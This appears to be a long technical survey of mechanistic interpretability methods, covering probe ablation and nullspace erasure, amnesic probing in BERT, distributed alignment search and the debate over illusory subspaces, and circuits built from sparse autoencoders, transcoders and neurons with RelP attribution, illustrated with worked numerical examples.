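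Wang and colleagues tested the method on XOR, which compares two numbers in binary and puts a 1 wherever their digits differ. The common eigenvectors for XOR are Hadamard patterns, which are lists of +1s and −1s. With two-digit binary numbers, XOR with 1 swaps 0 with 1 and 2 with 3, which turns + − + − into − + − +. They trained a network on XOR with the numbers from 0 to 63. During training, the neurons whose weights grew each became concentrated on a single Hadamard pattern, and test accuracy improved as more of these neurons appeared. This supports the prediction, though this correlation is weaker evidence than removing the patterns would give.

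The method has two main limits. It relies on an approximation that holds for a particular phase of training, and Wang and colleagues don't claim it holds throughout. It also needs matrices that share a full set of eigenvectors. The matrices for the triangle's group don't, because the order of its operations can change the result. The best one can do there is split the matrices into common blocks, as the group Fourier transform does.

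### Tasks with no known symmetry

Most tasks, including predicting text, have no known underlying group. If a task has a manageable number of inputs and outputs, a researcher can still estimate the matrices $\Phi_x$ from the data and check whether they nearly share eigenvectors. A quick test is to compare $\Phi_x\Phi_y$ with $\Phi_y\Phi_x$ for pairs of these matrices. If the two products are far apart, probably no single set of functions separates the task in this way.

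Researchers can also get the order of the inputs from the network. Zhong and colleagues found that when they plotted the numbers' vectors along the two directions in which the vectors varied most, the points usually formed a circle. Following the inputs around such a circle gives a candidate order. In Nguyen's network, a clean circle at frequency 47 would have given the discrete logarithm for one of the other generators. A circle at frequency 8 would have been less useful, because eight numbers share each point on it.

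An ordering found this way is easy to overfit. Any neuron's response looks smooth if one sorts the inputs by that response, and 112 inputs can be ordered in about 10^182 ways. The researcher should choose the order using some of the neurons, or one training run, and then test the same order on others. Repeating the whole search after shuffling each neuron's responses independently shows how much regularity the search can produce by chance. This control was less necessary for Nguyen's analysis, because his order came from number theory and left nothing to adjust.

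If the order passes, it only describes what the neurons encode, and the researcher has to remove the new components to find out whether the network uses them. If no order passes, the network may still represent the property along some direction in its activity. The researcher can look for that direction without a theory of the task, but needs examples in which the property's value is known.

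## Finding and testing a subspace with labelled examples

When no single neuron predicts the labels for a property well, a linear probe on the whole layer may still do so, and its weights give a direction to test. Researchers can ablate that direction, but the property often survives. Swapping the activity along the direction between two inputs is a more specific test, though it can change the output by a route that the network doesn't normally use.

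### A direction from a probe

For a yes-or-no property, the probe's weights give a single direction. For a property with *K* values, the probe has a weight vector for each value. Only the differences between these vectors affect the prediction, and they span a subspace of at most *K* − 1 dimensions.

Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, uses a two-number example to show that ablating such a direction may not remove the property. Suppose a layer stores a property *y* twice, so that $h = (y, y)$, and the probe puts all its weight on the first copy. Ablating the probe's direction leaves $(0, y)$. The old probe fails, but a new one can read *y* from the second copy just as well. The network's accuracy collapses if later layers read the first copy and doesn't change if they read the second. Neither result shows whether the network needs *y*, because the layer still contains it.

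A probe with equal weights on both copies would have predicted *y* equally well, and ablating its direction, (0.71, 0.71), would have left (0, 0). So the result of the ablation depends on which of several good probes training happened to find. A probe's weights can separate the two classes well without pointing in the direction the activity moves when the property changes.

For a yes-or-no property, the difference between the two class means gives that second direction. Ablating it makes the means equal in every coordinate. In the example, the difference is proportional to (1, 1), so ablation removes both copies. This direction is a better first choice than the probe's own weights, but a new probe might still exploit differences in the spread or shape of the two classes, so the researcher still has to fit one to check.

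### Refitting the probe after the ablation

Jiang made this check on small networks that track a changing state. In the Parity task, a network reads a string of 0s and 1s and reports at each position whether the number of 1s so far is odd. In a second task, it combines a sequence of rearrangements of three objects, and in a third, it reports how deeply nested the current position is in a string of brackets. Jiang trained five architectures four times each on every task, including transformers and Mamba, which updates a running state instead of using attention. Each network had four layers and 128 coordinates in its residual stream.

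A new probe trained after the ablation recovered the original probe's accuracy. For Mamba on Parity, accuracy was 0.987 before the ablation and 0.988 after, and for a transformer on brackets it was 1.000 both times. In 58 of the 60 trained networks, removing one direction changed the refitted probe's score by no more than 0.02. Accuracy also recovered when Jiang removed all *K* − 1 directions of the original probe.

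Ablating the probe's direction still seriously hurt performance in some cases. On the bracket task, the transformer lost much of its accuracy even though the nesting depth remained perfectly readable. The ablation showed that the network was sensitive to that direction, but not what would happen without the information.

This sensitivity also varied with depth, and probe accuracy didn't predict how. Jiang fine-tuned two pretrained models, Pythia 160M and Mamba 130M, on the bracket task. In Mamba, the probe did best at the last of the 24 layers (99.0 percent), but ablating its direction there lowered the model's accuracy by only 0.7 percentage points. Four layers earlier, the same kind of ablation lowered it by 46 points. The results varied a lot between training runs, but a researcher who tested only the layer with the best probe would have missed the largest effect.

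### Erasing the property step by step

Iterative nullspace projection, a method from 2020, repeats the ablation until no linear probe can predict the label. Each round trains a new probe and projects the activity onto that probe's nullspace, the set of directions in which the activity can change without affecting the probe's prediction.

1. Choose a layer, and make sure that the probe reads exactly the same vector that the intervention will change.
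2. Record that vector on labelled examples and fit a linear probe, keeping some examples for testing.
3. Subtract the component along the probe's direction *d* from every recorded vector: $h \leftarrow h - (d \cdot h)\,d$.
4. Fit a new probe from scratch on the result. If it beats chance on the held-out examples, return to step 3. Stop when it no longer does, or after a fixed number of directions, and report the accuracy that remains.
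5. Run the network with all the collected directions removed at once, and measure its performance on the task.
6. Repeat step 5 with random subspaces of the same dimension.

It is easy to record the wrong vector in the first step. A Mamba block returns its own output separately from the residual stream it received, and the stream after the block is their sum. A researcher who records the returned stream but intervenes on the sum is probing one block too early. Jiang found that these two vectors differed by 31 percent of their length in the middle of the model and by more than 90 percent at either end. Pythia has a similar problem, because the last vector returned by a common software library has already gone through the final normalization.

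Step 2 can introduce another mistake. Researchers often divide each coordinate by its standard deviation $\sigma_i$ before fitting the probe. To get the corresponding direction in the original activity, they then have to divide each weight by $\sigma_i$, which gives large weights to coordinates that barely vary. In pretrained Mamba on Parity, the activity varied no more along the resulting direction than along a random one, so ablating it could have had little effect. Jiang suggests comparing these variances first and disregarding a single-direction ablation when the variance along its direction is less than three times that along a random one.

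If erasing the property costs no more than erasing the random subspaces in step 6, there is no evidence that the network uses it.

### Amnesic probing in BERT

Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues introduced this use of erasure in *Amnesic Probing* (2020, cited earlier by its 2021 publication date). They removed six grammatical and semantic properties from BERT's final representations and measured how often the model still predicted the right word. That word was unmasked in the input, and BERT's accuracy before any erasure was about 94 percent. The figures below are percentages, except for the number of directions.

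| Property | Directions removed | Probe accuracy before | Word accuracy after erasure | Word accuracy after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 738 | 76.0 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
| Part of speech, fine | 585 | 89.5 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Part of speech, coarse | 264 | 92.3 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Type of named entity | 133 | 93.5 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 36 | 85.1 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
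| End of a phrase | 22 | 83.1 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Coarse parts of speech gave the clearest positive result. Erasing them lowered word-prediction accuracy by 32 points, while removing as many random directions lowered it by less than five. A probe could read phrase boundaries well, but erasing them slightly improved word prediction, which was the clearest negative result. Elazar and colleagues suggest that earlier layers may already have finished using this information.

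They also concluded that grammatical relations were important, but the control gives little support for this. Removing 738 directions from a 768-dimensional space leaves only 30, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage.

A second control tests whether the erasure removed only the property. Elazar and colleagues gave the correct label back to the model as an extra input and retrained the output layer, which should restore accuracy if nothing else was removed. Accuracy reached 97 percent for coarse parts of speech but only 74 percent for grammatical relations, so erasing grammatical relations must have removed other useful information too.

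The results also depend on the task. When Elazar and colleagues hid the word, as in BERT's training, BERT predicted it with 57 percent accuracy before any erasure. Erasing coarse part-of-speech information lowered accuracy to 33 percent, while erasing random directions lowered it to 55 percent.

### Erasure in the state-tracking models

Jiang applied the same procedure to the state-tracking models and measured the relative drop in accuracy,

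$$\frac{\text{accuracy before} - \text{accuracy after}}{\text{accuracy before} - \text{chance}},$$

which is 1 if the model falls to chance. The two pretrained models gave the following averages over four training runs, with a limit of 256 directions out of 768.

| Model and task | Probe before | Probe after | Chance | Drop from erasure | Drop from random subspace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M, Parity | 0.98 | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.02 |
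| Mamba 130M, Parity | 0.98 | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.01 |
| Pythia 160M, brackets | 0.99 | 0.42 | 0.09 | 0.92 | 0.42 |
| Mamba 130M, brackets | 0.99 | 0.49 | 0.09 | 0.71 | 0.10 |

On Parity, a drop of 0.71 would take a model from 99 percent accuracy to about 64 percent. Erasing random subspaces of equal size caused a drop of less than 0.03, so the damage is specific to the erased directions. The bracket results are harder to interpret, especially for Pythia, because removing a random third of the space caused a drop of 0.42.

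The erasure was also incomplete. Only 4 of the 16 runs reached chance within the limit, so complete erasure might do more damage. The drops varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.35 for Pythia on Parity.

In the small networks, erasing the subspace lowered performance by 0.78 to 0.98 in nine of the ten combinations of architecture and task that did not involve the bracket task. Erasing random subspaces lowered it by at most 0.04. Jiang contrasts the subspace results with single-direction ablation, which lowered performance by at most 4.9 percent on the same tasks, according to the main text. However, an appendix lists drops of 19 and 32 percent for two of the Parity networks, so the size of the contrast is uncertain.

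The large drops on Parity are not very surprising, because the erased property is the answer itself. Jiang erased it at the first layer where a probe could read it well, which was at or near the end of the model. Little computation remains after that layer, so the output almost has to depend on the erased property. The experiment is better evidence that erasure works where single-direction ablation fails than evidence about how these models compute parity.

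Erasure removes only what a linear probe can detect. In one run of the small Mamba on Parity, removing 23 directions from the last layer reduced the refitted probe's score to 0.514 (chance is 0.5), yet the model still solved the task. The layer's remaining activity must therefore have carried the answer in a form that the linear probe missed. Jiang also fitted small nonlinear probes before the erasure, and at the most readable layers they did at most 0.75 points better than linear ones. But this doesn't rule out nonlinear information surviving the erasure. According to Jiang, earlier attempts to erase nonlinear information blocked one kind of nonlinear probe but not others.

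### Swapping a subspace between two inputs

Erasing a subspace can show that a network depends on it, but not what its values mean. Swapping in the subspace's activity from another input tests a more specific claim. The researcher proposes a simple algorithm that the network might be using, with a variable that the subspace might hold. If the hypothesis is right, the swap should change the output exactly as changing that variable would.

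In the earlier sentence about Mary and John, John gives someone a drink and GPT-2 small continues with "Mary". The model might do this by recording whether the repeated name came first or second, then using that position to pick the other name. If so, replacing the recorded position with the one from the same sentence with "John and Mary" at the start should make the model answer "John".

Distributed alignment search looks for a subspace that behaves this way. Geiger and colleagues, whose 20-degree example showed how the neuron basis can give a false negative, developed it to learn the rotation instead of having to guess it. Call the input that receives the swap the base, *b*, and the other input the source, *s*. If the columns of $V$ are perpendicular directions of length one, the swap is

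$$h_b' = h_b + VV^\top(h_s - h_b).$$

This replaces the base's activity inside the subspace and leaves everything perpendicular to it alone. Let $y^*(b, s)$ be the answer that the algorithm gives when its variable takes the value from *s* and everything else comes from *b*. The search then solves

$$\min_{V}\ \sum_{(b,s)} -\log p\big(y^*(b,s) \mid b;\ \text{do}(h_b = h_b')\big) \quad\text{subject to } V^\top V = I.$$

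Gradient descent adjusts only $V$, not the network's weights. The usual score is interchange intervention accuracy, the share of held-out swaps after which the network gives the predicted answer.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) searched GPT-2 small for a single direction that holds the name position. Swapping along the best direction gave the predicted answer 70 percent of the time in the residual stream after layer 8 (counting from zero), but only 4 percent of the time in the MLP neurons of the same layer.

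They also searched each of layer 8's attention heads separately, and none scored above 0 percent. The two most important heads together scored below 20 percent, while the attention layer's full output scored 48 percent. A head-by-head search would therefore have missed the variable. But the score counts only swaps that change the answer, so a head that scores 0 percent may still contribute.

The researcher also has to choose the number of directions. One is too few for the circle of weekdays mentioned earlier. Lee and colleagues report that some language models arrange numbers in spirals, which also need more than one direction. Wu and colleagues also used a variant of the search that learns the number of directions along with the rotation.

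### Swaps that use a dormant pathway

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?*, showed that a swap can change the output as predicted even when the subspace doesn't normally carry the variable. Their smallest example is a linear network that copies its input *x* to its output:

$$h = (x,\ 0,\ x), \qquad y = 0\cdot h_1 + 2h_2 + h_3$$

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output, so it is disconnected. The second would affect the output but is always zero, so it is dormant. Only the third unit carries the signal from the input to the output.

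We can now swap along the direction (0.71, 0.71, 0), which mixes the first two units, using *x* = 1 as the base and *x* = 5 as the source. The difference in activity is (4, 0, 4), and its component along this direction is (2, 2, 0). The new activity is (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the swap had transferred the input. The disconnected unit supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the swap moved part of that difference into the dormant unit. Swapping either of these units alone would have left the output at 1.

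MLP layers have many dimensions in which such combinations can form. Layer 8 of GPT-2 small has 3,072 neurons but writes to a residual stream of only 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on the layer's output. Its neurons can also respond to a signal passing through the residual stream to a later layer, even if the MLP layer contributes nothing to the task. A search that rewards only changes in the output can combine these responses with a direction that affects the output. Makelov and colleagues therefore expect such combined directions in most MLP layers between two components that communicate.

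To detect this, they split the learned direction into a disconnected part and the rest, and repeated the swap using only the rest. They also swapped the layer's whole activity. The results below show what percentage of the correct name's logit lead each swap removed on average, and what share of answers it flipped. A lead reduction above 100 percent means the wrong name ended up ahead on average.

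| Activity swapped | Residual stream: lead removed | Residual stream: answers flipped | MLP neurons: lead removed | MLP neurons: answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All of it | 124% | 55% | −8% | 0% |
| Learned direction | 141% | 75% | 47% | 4% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 128% | 63% | 14% | 0.2% |

(No part of the residual stream is disconnected from every later layer, so for that location they used the part that the three name-mover heads can't read.)

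The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its disconnected part, and swapping all the neurons has the opposite effect from swapping that direction alone. The residual-stream direction passes both checks. It is also similar to the direction to which the name movers' attention is most sensitive, with a cosine similarity of 0.78, compared with about 0.03 for random directions.

Makelov and colleagues then replaced the MLP layer's weights with random matrices, and the search found a direction with a stronger effect than before. A successful search in an MLP layer is therefore weak evidence that the layer has learned to represent the variable.

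### The reply from Wu and colleagues

Wu and colleagues reject the word "illusion". They argue that these directions reflect how the network represents information, and that ordinary inputs will often vary along directions that don't affect the next matrix's output. They therefore don't think that having a disconnected part is a reason to reject a direction.

They apply the same check to the copying network's third unit, which everyone agrees is the real carrier. Its direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into a disconnected part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and the rest, (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they use only the rest, they calculate an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so the genuine direction fails the check.

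This result depends on not rescaling the shortened direction. If one rescales it to length one, the swap gives 5 and the genuine direction passes, although Wu and colleagues expected rescaling to make the failure worse. But the mixed direction from the previous example then passes too. The network has only one output, so only one direction in its hidden layer matters, and removing the disconnected part of either direction leaves that one. With or without rescaling, the check can't distinguish a real carrier from a dormant pathway in this network.

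The check is more informative in GPT-2, where swapping the whole MLP layer supports the same conclusion without relying on a split. Wu and colleagues interpret the 4 percent in the MLP layer as a failure to find anything, so they don't claim that the layer carries the name position either. Makelov and colleagues had already argued that removing 47 percent of the lead is a lot for one component, since three such components together would change the answer. Wu and colleagues point out that a percentage of the lead can also be misleading. If the model prefers one name with a probability of 0.505 and a swap lowers this to 0.5025, the lead falls by half but the behaviour barely changes. It is best to report both measures.

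Wu and colleagues have a stronger objection to a second experiment, in which Makelov and colleagues searched for directions that change a fact, such as making GPT-2 XL complete "The Eiffel Tower is in" with "Rome". They trained a separate direction for each pair of facts. Such a direction only has to produce one known answer, so it fits the trivial hypothesis "return the source's answer". Wu and colleagues argue that researchers should train a direction on many examples and test it on different ones. The name-position experiment met this standard, with new names, objects, places and sentence templates in the test set.

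The two groups agree on most of the measurements, and Geiger co-wrote both the reply and the 2024 conference version of the paper it criticizes. Whatever the effect is called, Makelov and colleagues' advice is sensible for a researcher who wants to know what a network does on ordinary inputs. They recommend searching in the residual stream, which every signal at that token position has to pass through, and checking which components write to the direction and which read from it.

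### Maps flexible enough to fit any algorithm

Distributed alignment search allows only rotations, so it can miss a variable that the network stores in a nonlinear form. Lee and colleagues describe a recurrent network that stores token positions in concentric layers, so that no single direction separates them. An obvious extension replaces the rotation with a flexible invertible function $\varphi$, swaps some coordinates of $\varphi(h)$, and converts the result back with $\varphi^{-1}$.

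The problem is that $\varphi$ can do the algorithm's work itself. Suppose a layer simply holds two inputs, P and Q, in separate units, and the rest of the network computes "P and Q". Someone proposes that the layer has already computed whether the inputs are equal, and that the network answers "true" if they are equal and P is true. A flexible map can relabel the four possible activity vectors to fit:

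| P, Q | Relabelled as (equal?, P) | Network's answer |
|---|---|---|
| true, true | (yes, true) | true |
| true, false | (no, true) | false |
| false, true | (no, false) | false |
| false, false | (yes, false) | false |

Swapping the "equal?" entry from the first row into the second gives (yes, true), which $\varphi^{-1}$ converts into the activity for two true inputs. The network then outputs "true", as the proposed algorithm predicts. Every other swap also gives the predicted output, so the hypothesis scores 100 percent even though the layer has computed nothing. A rotation can't do this, because no direction gives one reading for both equal cases and a different reading for both unequal ones.

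In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025), Sutter, Minder and colleagues proved that, under assumptions they consider reasonable, an unrestricted map can align any network with any algorithm. They also reported perfect interchange accuracy on the two-name task for language models with random weights, which can't do the task.

The most direct control is therefore to repeat the search on an untrained copy of the network, using the same kind of map. If the score is just as high, it reflects the map and not anything the network has learned. The researcher should also try to fit rival algorithms that predict different answers after a swap. Testing on new inputs is still necessary, but it only detects a map that has memorized its training examples, because a map that has learned the algorithm will also score well on new inputs.

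Restricting the map to rotations avoids the worst of this, but the restriction is an assumption about how networks store information. That assumption is easiest to defend where a later matrix reads the property directly, as in the case Saurez and colleagues analysed. A rotation still needs an untrained control, since Makelov and colleagues' search succeeded through a random MLP layer using a single direction.

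## Learned feature dictionaries compared with neurons

Probes and alignment searches need labels, so they find only properties that a researcher has thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders and transcoders learn a long list of directions, called a dictionary, from unlabelled activity. On a grammar task, neurons did just as well as these learned directions once researchers read the neurons in the right place and chose them with a better method. Researchers had adopted dictionaries because they expected neurons to be poor units of analysis.

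### Sparse autoencoders and transcoders

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) approximates an activity vector $x$ as a combination of a few directions from its dictionary. An encoder calculates how active each entry is, and a decoder adds up the entries' directions:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat x = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

Column *j* of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction of entry *j*, and $z_j$ is its activity. (Many papers call the entries "features", but they may not match the properties that the network represents.) Training minimizes

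$$\mathcal L = \mathbb E\big[\lVert x - \hat x\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\big].$$

The first term penalizes reconstruction error, and the second penalizes the sum of the entries' activities, which pushes most of them to zero. Some newer versions limit the number of active entries directly. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used 73,728 entries for the 2,304 coordinates of Gemma 2 2B's residual stream, with between 80 and 320 active at a time.

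The case for SAEs rests on superposition. Even if a layer has more features than neurons, a dictionary can give each feature its own entry. If only a few features are active on any input, their true directions should describe the layer's activity sparsely, so training for sparsity might find those directions. Dictionary entries also score higher than neurons on automated interpretability tests, according to *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026).

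An SAE describes a layer's activity but not the computation that produced it. A transcoder reads the input $x$ of an MLP layer and approximates the layer's output $y$:

$$z = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \hat y = W_{\text{dec}}z + b_{\text{dec}}, \qquad \mathcal L = \mathbb E\big[\lVert y - \hat y\rVert_2^2 + \lambda\lVert z\rVert_1\big]$$

A transcoder has the same form as a simple MLP layer, but it is much wider and few of its units are active at once. Because it replaces the MLP layer's nonlinear step, a researcher who holds the attention patterns and normalization fixed can calculate how strongly a unit in one layer affects a unit in a later one.

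Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025), in *Circuit Tracing*, used cross-layer transcoders, whose entries read from one layer but can contribute to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones:

$$\hat y^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell'\le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell'\to\ell}\, z^{\ell'}$$

Their loss adds the squared errors over all layers to a sparsity penalty,

$$\lambda\sum_{\ell}\sum_i \tanh\big(c\,\lVert w_i^{\ell}\rVert\, z_i^{\ell}\big),$$

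where $w_i^{\ell}$ joins all the output vectors of entry *i*. The tanh function levels off at 1, so the penalty roughly counts the active entries instead of adding up their activities. The largest dictionary for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million entries. Even for Gemma 2 9B, a small model by comparison with commercial ones, Ameisen and colleagues estimate that training would take about 3,800 hours on an H100 processor.

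### Sparsity in the weights

Two other approaches work on a trained network's weights. One of them, parameter decomposition, splits the weights into components, in the hope that each carries out one part of the computation. The paper that introduced the disputed compressed-computation network used this approach. Ameisen and colleagues say that such methods have had initial success in small-scale settings.

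The other approach is to train a model whose weights are mostly zero, so that each neuron has few connections. Arora and colleagues cite a 2025 paper by Gao and colleagues, *Weight-Sparse Transformers Have Interpretable Circuits*, as evidence that such sparsity makes a model easier to interpret. But this approach requires training a new model, so it doesn't explain the models people already use.

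### Faithfulness and completeness

To compare neurons with dictionary entries, researchers can look for the smallest circuit of each kind that accounts for a behaviour. Let $m(M)$ be the average of some measure for the full model, and $m(\varnothing)$ its average when every candidate unit is mean-ablated. For a circuit *C*, $m(C)$ is the average when only the units outside *C* are ablated, and $m(M\setminus C)$ the average when only the units in *C* are. Then

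$$\text{faithfulness} = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}, \qquad \text{completeness} = \frac{m(M\setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}.$$

A perfect circuit has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. (The second name is confusing, because a lower score is better.)

Suppose the correct verb form leads the wrong one by 5 logits in the full model and by 1 when all units are ablated. If the circuit alone gives a lead of 4.6, its faithfulness is 3.6/4, or 0.9. If ablating the circuit leaves a lead of 1.8, its completeness is 0.8/4, or 0.2.

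Completeness matters because components can be redundant. In the earlier example, where either neuron A or neuron B is enough, a circuit containing only A has a perfect faithfulness of 1. But B still works when A is ablated, so the circuit's completeness is also 1, the worst possible score. A circuit containing both neurons has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0.

Circuit sizes also depend on which total researchers measure contributions against. Oskin found that a single prediction seemed to rest on between 3,000 and 200,000 components when he measured each contribution to the logit as a share of the absolute total. When he used the net total, the count fell to dozens. If the positive contributions add up to 40 and the negative ones to −30, a few components that together contribute 9 account for 90 percent of the net total of 10, but only 13 percent of the absolute total of 70.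 The smaller set of components is easier to understand, but it leaves the opposing contributions unexplained. Faithfulness and completeness don't have this problem, because researchers measure them by running the ablated model.

### Circuits for subject-verb agreement

Arora and colleagues made this comparison in Llama 3.1 8B, using four versions of the grammar task mentioned at the start. In the first, the model has to continue "The parents" with "are" rather than "is". In the second, it has to continue "The secretaries near the cars" with "have" rather than "has". The subject comes before a relative clause in the third version and inside one in the fourth. Each version had 300 pairs of sentences for choosing the circuit and 40 for testing it. The sentences in a pair differed only in whether the subject was singular or plural, and *m* was the logit of the correct verb form minus the logit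 of the other form.

The researchers gave each unit an attribution score, which estimates its effect on *m*. They then kept the *k* highest-scoring units and replaced the rest with their averages, for different values of *k*. They compared four sets of native coordinates: MLP neurons (taken just before $W_{\text{out}}$), MLP outputs, attention outputs and the residual stream. For the last three, they also tested public SAEs with eight times as many entries as the activity had dimensions. The SAE circuits could include the SAE's reconstruction error as a unit.

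With integrated gradients, a common scoring method, circuits of MLP neurons were about 100 times smaller than circuits of MLP outputs, but SAE circuits were somewhat smaller still. With another method, RelP, about 200 neurons gave almost perfect faithfulness and completeness, matching the SAE entries. The model has 458,752 MLP neurons, and a neuron counts twice in a circuit if it appears at two token positions.

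In Gemma 2 2B and 9B, neurons again formed much smaller circuits than MLP outputs and performed similarly to SAE entries. In the 2B model, widening the SAE from about 16,000 to 65,000 entries made little difference to circuit size.

More neurons than MLP outputs had extreme scores, so a smaller circuit of neurons was enough for the same total effect. The highest-scoring neurons were spread across the model's layers, while the highest-scoring MLP outputs were concentrated in the last two.

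Many of the chosen neurons make sense for the task. On inputs such as "The secretaries near the cars", middle-layer neurons responded to whether the subject was singular or plural, and neurons in the last layers responded to whether the coming verb was. One neuron in layer 17 responded to plural nouns in several languages. But a small circuit can still contain polysemantic neurons, which are harder to summarize. One neuron in layer 30 had positive activity at the end of English phrases that join two names, and negative activity on plural nouns and verbs in languages such as German and Ukrainian.

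### Why the scoring method changed the result

Ablating each of 458,752 neurons in turn would be slow. Gradients give a faster estimate of each neuron's effect on *m*. A neuron's gradient is the rate at which *m* changes with the neuron's activity *v*, and one backward pass calculates it for every neuron. The simplest score, attribution patching, multiplies the gradient by the difference in the neuron's activity between the two sentences of a pair, $\Delta v = v(x) - v(x')$.

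This works only if *m* changes at a steady rate with *v*. Suppose *m* rises from 0 to 1 as *v* does, then stays at 1. If *v* is 2 on one sentence and 0 on the other, the neuron's true effect is 1. But the gradient at *v* = 2 is zero, so the neuron's score is zero.

Integrated gradients averages the gradient over the whole range between the two values:

$$\text{IG}_v = \Delta v\int_0^1 \left.\frac{\partial m}{\partial v}\right|_{v(x')+\alpha\Delta v} d\alpha$$

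In the example, the gradient is 1 over the first half of the range and 0 over the second, so the score is 2 × ½ = 1, which is correct. If a researcher changed one neuron at a time and calculated the integral exactly, the score would always equal the effect of swapping that neuron's activity. Arora and colleagues approximated the integral with ten backward passes, and noted that earlier work found the method noisy in deep models.

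RelP needs only one backward pass. It calculates the gradient in a version of the model that holds some nonlinear factors at their values for the current input. These factors are the attention patterns, the divisor in each normalization step, and part of the MLP layer's nonlinearity. The score is then

$$\text{RelP}_v = \Delta v\,\frac{\partial m_{\text{frozen}}}{\partial v}.$$

The nonlinearity in Llama's MLP layers is SiLU, which multiplies its input by the input's sigmoid. For an input of −2, the sigmoid is 0.12 and SiLU gives −0.24. The ordinary gradient there is −0.09, and multiplying it by the input gives +0.18, which has the wrong sign. With the sigmoid held at 0.12, the gradient is 0.12 and the same calculation gives −0.24, which is exactly how much the output changes when the input goes from 0 to −2.

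RelP also halves the gradient at each product in a gated layer, because multiplying inputs by gradients would otherwise count the product twice. For example, if the inputs are 2 and 3, their product is 6. The gradient for each input is the other input, so the uncorrected total is 2 × 3 + 3 × 2 = 12.

These changes can make a big difference. *RelP* (Rezaei Jafari, Eberle and Khakzar, 2025) compared both fast scores with the results of swapping activity in GPT-2 Large, on sentences like the one about Mary and John. For MLP outputs, the correlation with the swapping results was 0.006 for attribution patching and 0.956 for RelP.

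RelP may also handle some redundancy better. In an extreme case, two neurons each add 5 along the same direction, and the residual stream contains nothing else. Normalization scales the total to the same length whether one or both neurons are active, so ablating either one alone has no effect, and integrated gradients applied to one neuron at a time gives each a score of zero. RelP keeps the normalization divisor fixed at its original value, so each neuron gets half the credit. This could explain part of RelP's advantage, but Arora and colleagues didn't test whether it does.

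The size of a circuit therefore depends on both the units and the method that ranks them. If 100 neurons perform a computation but a noisy ranking scatters them among the top 1,000, the circuit has to include about 1,000 neurons to capture them all. A researcher could then wrongly attribute the circuit's size to the use of neurons as units. In Llama, switching to RelP helped SAEs on MLP outputs only slightly and didn't help SAEs on the residual stream, so the previous method had made neurons look worse relative to SAEs.

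RelP only matched a version of attribution patching when Arora and colleagues also tested it on a benchmark whose circuits consist of whole attention heads and MLP layers. Both methods had an average error of 0.08.

### Naming the capital of Texas

Arora and colleagues then examined a task with an intermediate step. A model could answer "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?" by first identifying the state as Texas and then retrieving its capital, Austin. A 2025 study had used cross-layer transcoders to find these steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Arora and colleagues looked for them among the neurons of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct.

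The researchers kept the neurons whose RelP score was at least 0.5 percent of the sum of the five highest logits. They excluded 12 neurons that appeared in every dataset and at many token positions, which left 257. They then read automatically generated descriptions of these neurons and chose 23 by hand. These fell into six groups, which they labelled "capital", "state", "Dallas", "Texas", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

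The researchers tested the groups by multiplying each group's activity by a factor between −4 and 4. For five of the six groups, this changed the model's top answer in a way that fitted the label. Suppressing the "Texas" group, for example, made the model name the capitals of other states. Steering the "state" group did not change the top answer.

These six groups match those from the Haiku study, but this is less surprising because the researchers already knew which groups to look for and set aside 234 of the 257 neurons. The steering tests are better evidence, although some of the factors were large enough to push neurons far outside their usual range. A comparison with random groups of high-scoring neurons would show how specific the effects were.

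The researchers tested one neuron in layer 23, whose description links it to the word "is" in statements about state capitals, on all 50 questions in the dataset. They multiplied its activity by factors from 0 to 2. For most questions, this could switch the top answer from the capital to the state, such as from "Austin" to "Texas". This is a strong effect for a single neuron, but it suggests only that the neuron helps the model answer with a capital rather than a state, not that it stores which capital is correct.

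### Thresholded neurons against transcoders

Ameisen and colleagues had earlier reached a less favourable conclusion about neurons. In an 18-layer language model, they set neurons to zero when their activity fell below a cut-off, and tried a range of cut-offs. They chose this baseline because they had found neurons easier to interpret when their activity is high. Both ordinary and cross-layer transcoders did substantially better than the remaining neurons on reconstruction, sparsity and automated interpretability scores.

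The two studies tested neurons in different ways:

| | Ameisen and colleagues | Arora and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Neurons kept | Those with high activity | Those with a high estimated effect on the output |
| Other neurons | Set to zero | Set to their averages |
| Text | Varied | Four sentence templates |
| Main measures | Reconstruction, sparsity, interpretability | Circuit size, faithfulness, completeness |
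| Result for neurons | Worse than transcoders | About as good as SAEs |

High activity is a poor guide to importance, because a neuron's contribution also depends on its output weight. Suppose neuron A has an activity of 10 and an output weight of 0.1 towards the correct token, while neuron B has an activity of 1 and a weight of 3. An activity cut-off of 2 keeps A, which contributes 1, and removes B, which contributes 3. In a gated layer, the cut-off would also remove every neuron with negative activity. Oskin reports that nearly half of the components carrying a prediction in gated models have negative activity.

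Arora and colleagues point out that the earlier study didn't include the most direct comparison, running the same tracing method on neurons instead of transcoder entries. Ameisen and colleagues themselves expected graphs made from raw neurons to be useful. The two results are compatible, since a well-chosen set of neurons can account for a particular behaviour even though dropping weakly active neurons damages a model on general text.

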